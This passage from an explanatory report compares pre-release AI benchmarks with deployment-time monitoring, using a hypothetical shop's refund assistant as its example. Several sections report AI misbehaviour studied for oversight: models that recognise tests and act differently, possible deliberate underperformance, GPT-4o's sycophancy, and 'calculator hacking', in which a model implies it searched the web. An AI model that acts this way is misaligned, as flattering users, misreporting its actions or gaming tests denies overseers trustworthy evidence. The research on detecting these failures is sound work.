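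The choice of features is harder to defend. The rubric comes from research on how people work with computers. A rubric built around reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is scored, would have exposed different gaps. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that their rubric is neither neutral nor exhaustive, and say other rubrics would complement it. That is reasonable, but the shop's main worry is whether a system follows a company's rules, and only one of the eight features, realistic workflow, covers that.

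### Models that recognise tests

A score may also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Let t be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests, and d the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. If it breaks a rule at rate v₁ when it treats a case as a test and v₀ when it does not, then

deployed rate − tested rate = (t − d) × (v₀ − v₁)

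With t at 0.99, d at 0.05, v₁ at 1% and v₀ at 2%, the rate would be about 1% in the test and about 1.9% in real use. If v₁ and v₀ are equal, recognition makes no difference to the score. The gap can also be negative, since a model that treats the consequences of a test as unreal might behave worse there.

Researchers have measured how well models recognise evaluations much better than they have measured the effects of that recognition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as evaluations or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It recognised both private and public tests, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

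*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, taken from benchmarks and from conversations and coding sessions that users had made public. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Such studies partly measure writing style, since all the models judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be less test-like than those with other models.

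Both studies asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise but not whether they think about it without being asked. Williams and colleagues therefore also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning. The monitor found reasoning about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.12% of production conversations.

The evidence that models act differently when they recognize an evaluation is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original wording, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

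On average, the models were slightly safer when told the situation was real than when told about a grader, which does not support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety. Framing did matter in other comparisons. One small model refused 16.5% of tasks when they were framed as real and 10.7% when they were framed as hypothetical. The experiment does not show how a model behaves when it infers for itself that it is being tested, and most of the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

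Some developers already discount their own results for this reason. In its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant rates of test awareness and added that the model does not always put it into words.

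### An update that passed its checks

A benchmark covers only the tasks and faults its designers thought of, while people use an assistant for whatever they like. Even a long, realistic benchmark can miss a fault it does not score. For example, Salle and colleagues found that agents could lose their rules during compaction and still score well.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why pre-release checks didn't stop the update.

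The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The fixed tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

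The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT-4o rollback is good evidence for monitoring, since two days of use revealed sycophancy that the checks before release had missed. It's weaker evidence against testing before release, because OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model and could have tested for it. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests to its launch process.

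Testing the update on real users also failed to prevent the mistake, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The shop could make the same error by judging its assistant on customer ratings, since a customer who receives a refund by mistake will probably rate the conversation highly.

OpenAI also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. This gives some weight to testers' reports of faults that no one has measured yet.

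### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make testing more like use. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
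4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, though the method included a change made after that model's release. They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One used OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same.

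| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right about whether a rate would rise or fall, for disallowed content | 92%, against 54% for difficult prompts |
| The same, for all kinds of misbehaviour | 84% |
| Correlation between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4: closer than the forecast from difficult prompts | 6 of 9 kinds |
| GPT-5.4: closer than assuming no change | 11 of 20 kinds |

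The first two rows count only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The correlation looks more impressive than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others. A forecaster who knew only which kinds were common would also get a high correlation.

The last row is a better test, and there the method had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Among the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. A forecast is most useful for rates that change this much, but a developer can't know in advance which ones will.

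The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test and production environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. The test's accuracy therefore depended on how closely its environment matched the deployed system, even though it was built from real conversations.

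The method largely removes the cues that let a model recognise a test. GPT-5.2 labelled at most about 14% of simulated conversations as evaluations, which is no more than 2.6 times the production rate. In the formula above, t − d falls from about 0.94 to less than 0.09, so even a model that behaves quite differently in tests would distort the result much less.

Simulations can easily miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also tests one reply at a time, and an agent's tools depend on files and accounts that may have changed since the original conversation.

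In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the tools' responses. A judging model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two apart.

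Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An independent researcher could therefore use the method to get a rough picture of how a chatbot will behave, but not an agent.

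Williams and colleagues also found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. A forecast made at release can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

### Benchmarks and deployment-time instruments, point by point

Configuration records, enforced rules and monitoring provide evidence that a benchmark can't, but they have costs and weaknesses of their own:

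| | Benchmark before release | Records, rules and monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Responses or actions on chosen tasks, usually in a simple harness | Real requests and actions in the deployer's own configuration |
| When | Before customers use the model; later only if somebody reruns it | During use; enforced rules act before an action, reviews of logs after it |
| Cost | Mostly once per model, and many deployers can use the result | Every deployer pays, for as long as the system runs |
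| Comparability | High if all models get the same tasks and harness | Low, because customers and rules differ |
| Ways to game it | Train on the questions; publish the score from the most favourable harness | Define violations narrowly; review few conversations; pick a flattering measure |
| Who must cooperate | Whoever controls access to the model; nobody if the weights are public | The deployer, and often the model provider and tool suppliers |

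A strong argument for benchmarks is that they reduce duplicate work. If 500 similar shops each spent 50 hours a month reading conversations, that would total 25,000 hours a month, much of it spent rediscovering the same faults in the same few models. A shared benchmark could identify those faults once, but it could not identify faults specific to one shop, such as an outdated paragraph in its manual.

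Deployers can find problems with less effort by searching where they are likely to occur. OpenAI had models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened. The conversations they flagged were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a search would catch little flattery, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

Comparable scores are useful only if they measure something stable. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, where 1 would be perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to show whether the score is useless or very reliable, so a combined score is a poor basis for approving or refusing a release. Scores on a single, well-defined task are easier to defend.

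Providers can game benchmarks, and deployers can game their own monitoring. A provider gains from a high benchmark score, while a deployer may gain from not finding its own mistakes. An outsider can check a provider's score by rerunning a public benchmark, but to check a deployer's monitoring they need access to logs that the deployer controls.

### Harms that monitoring would find too late

Monitoring finds failures after they happen, which is acceptable when the failure is a $64 refund but not when a model gives somebody working instructions for a biological weapon. Enforcing a rule on tool calls would not help either, because the harm lies in the text itself. Filters on inputs and outputs can help, but somebody has to decide before release how strong they need to be.

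For harms like this, the quantity of interest is the worst behaviour that anyone could get out of the model:

worst case = the maximum of f(M, S, C) over every S and C that a malicious user could arrange

Testing a model without its safeguards is a sensible way to estimate what it can do, because the ordinary harness would hide what the testers are looking for. The estimate will tend to be too low, since testers try only some setups and a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform.

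Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. Each section of the card names the configuration that Anthropic tested, so a reader can tell whether a result concerns the underlying model or the product most people use.

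Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to assess the most serious risks. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. The assessment therefore helped determine what the harness had to contain, although it was mostly done without taking the harness into account. The card also has evidence that a model's surroundings affect how it handles less extreme harmful requests, because the safety instructions in the prompt of Anthropic's own chat product improved the model's handling of them.

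Model tests matter even more for open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the system prompt and the filters, or train the model further to undo its refusals. The provider can't recall the copies, so testing before release is its last chance to find a reason not to publish. Deployment-time governance still protects the customers of a responsible deployer. If the kitchen shop runs an open-weight model, the $100 check in its refund code still works, but it doesn't affect what others do with their copies.

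### Testing a stated configuration

For ordinary deployments, a middle course is to test the system as it will run, state exactly what the test covered, and repeat the test when the deployer's change plan calls for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a form with six entries for such a statement:

- the level of the claim, from the model alone to the deployed system;
- the evidence about the model;
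- the evidence about interaction with users;
- the scaffolding used in the test;
- the deployment context;
- the configurations that the claim covers.

Testers may write "not measured" in any entry on the form. The shop's last entry might list the dated model version, version 14 of its prompt and version 2.3 of its refund code, and limit the claim to English-speaking retail customers. Testers can still test badly when they use the form, but a claim about a deployed system would look poorly supported if four entries below it read "not measured".

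*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents. Before release, a candidate agent handles simulated conversations. It gets the same tool definitions as the live agent, but tools that would change something return invented results in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes.

The simulation caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that interprets the model's tool requests. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the faulty server. But the simulation does not check what the real tools do. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting it to the bank's systems and keeping it consistent with them. Nubank uses the simulation to reject poor candidates and bases the decision to deploy on results with real customers.

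The kitchen shop could also use a small version of OpenAI's method. If it receives 5,000 requests for large refunds a year and keeps transcripts for 90 days, it has about 1,200 on file and could run a new model version on all of them in an afternoon. Because each transcript contains the previous version's replies, this would test only the new version's next step. The shop would need a simulated refund tool so that the test doesn't issue real refunds.

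*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a similar sequence against deliberate attacks, with stress tests before deployment, then logging, monitoring and a procedure for escalating incidents. A useful addition from OpenAI's method is to record the expected failure rate before release and compare it with the actual rate. If the shop's test predicted mistakes in 1% of conversations and its reviewers then find them in 3%, the shop should work out what the test missed before relying on it to approve the next version.
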